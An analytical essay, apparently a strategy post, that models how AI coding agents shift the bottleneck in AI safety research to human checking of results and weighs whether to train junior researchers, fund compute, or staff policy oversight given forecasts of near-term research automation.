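Suppose a team has five people who each work 200 days a year. If each experiment takes one person eight days to build and run and two days to check, the team finishes 100 a year. If AI agents then cut the eight days to 0.8, checking still takes two days, because a person has to read the code, look through the raw results and rule out other explanations.

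| | Days to build and run | Days to check | Experiments per year | Share of time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 8 | 2 | 100 | 20% |
| Building ten times cheaper | 0.8 | 2 | 357 | 71% |
| Building a hundred times cheaper | 0.08 | 2 | 481 | 96% |
| Building ten times cheaper, checking twice as fast | 0.8 | 1 | 556 | 56% |

The team does 3.6 times as many experiments, far short of ten times as many. Checking is now the bottleneck, so doubling its speed helps more than making the experiments another ten times faster to run. The team now needs 1.4 people if only 100 experiments are worth doing, and 14 if 1,000 are.

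The limit is tighter if only two of the five have enough experience to check results. Those two can check 200 experiments a year. One junior can build that many in 160 days, less than a working year, so the other two juniors have nothing useful to do. The first of them to learn to check results lets the team do another 100 experiments a year.

Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to programming. If researchers spend half their time coding and can't skip the other half, even free and instant code can at most double their output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

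Computing power can also limit the pace of research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in her simple model the pace at which methods improve rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

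Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits the model, although people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Under the same model, a safety group whose agents do ten times the work with the same computing budget would progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

### Computing power instead of juniors

One response is to stop training juniors and spend the money on AI agents and the computing power to run them. Agents can start immediately, without three years of a senior researcher's attention. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

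Closing a fellowship to pay for coding agents wouldn't buy much, though. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on these agents, more than MATS pays a fellow for 12 weeks. At that rate, the money for a whole MATS round's stipends and computing would cover one researcher for less than a year. Most people use far less, but the funder would still add little to what the big companies spend.

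More computing power also doesn't help a team that is limited by how much work it can check. If the field stopped training juniors, it would have too few seniors a few years later. That would be a disaster unless AI had better judgement than people by then, in which case the shortage would hardly matter.

### People who can direct AI systems

A second response is to keep training juniors, but teach them to choose questions and check AI's work. This fits what employers say they want and adds people where the example team is short of them. It also lets people test new ideas with agents without first raising money and hiring a team. Some people suggested to MATS Research that combining new ideas with automated research could speed up safety work.

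Agents may make judgement harder to learn, because researchers usually learn it by doing the routine work that agents now do. Someone who has never spent a week tracking down a bug may not notice when a result is too good to be true. But a fellow who could once finish one experiment in 12 weeks might now direct ten in that time, writing down a prediction before each and learning from the predictions she got wrong. A programme could also give fellows an agent's work with planted errors and see how many they find.

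These skills could lose their value too. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Spending two years learning a skill is a poor use of time if AI acquires it in one. But METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that in late 2026 people were clearly better than AI at one kind of judgement or more.

### Recruiting for policy and oversight

Some jobs need people even if AI could do them, because someone has to be answerable for the decisions. Voters can't remove a model from office, and a regulator that relied on Anthropic's model to inspect Anthropic would be depending on the company it was inspecting. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but accepts that whether and how to go ahead must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

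Faster research also makes officials' work harder. If a company makes two years of progress in one year, officials have half as long to examine each advance. AI can help them read documents and run tests, but they still have to question employees and defend their decisions in court.

Repeating METR's eleven-week assessment every quarter at four companies would take eight or nine full-time people. They would study only one question, and governments would need other people to act on the answers, but the total would still be far below BlueDot's target of 100,000.

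### Training that takes three years

All three responses depend on the timing of the decisive period, when people make the choices that determine how advanced AI turns out. The table shows how many years of useful work a trainee can do before then.

| Time to become useful | Decisive period in 2 years | In 4 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 years | 0 | 1 | 7 |
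| 5 years | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the decisive period is four years away instead of ten, three-year training loses 86% of its value and six-month training loses 63%. If it is two years away, three-year training produces nothing in time. Training also uses the time of senior people, the field's scarcest labour. A junior who takes up a tenth of a senior's time for two years uses more than two months of it.

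Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this projection and thinks time is running out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep research from accelerating further over the next year. A MATS fellow who starts in January 2027 and takes a six-month extension would finish around October, about five months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

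But Todd's forecast extends a recent trend at a single company, and Naam's figures suggest AI is much further from doing real research on its own. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google's Gemini models, also thinks full self-improvement is still far away. The decisive period could also last for years, in which case people who finish training after it begins would still be useful.

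If the three dates in the table are equally likely, a six-month trainee would do an average of 4.8 years of useful work and a three-year trainee 2.7. Nearly 90% of the three-year trainee's expected work comes from the case in which the decisive period is ten years away, so long training is useful mainly if progress is slow. It may still be worthwhile, because a field that prepared only for 2028 would be badly short of experienced people in 2036. But it is a poor use of the supervisors who would be needed most if the short forecasts are right.
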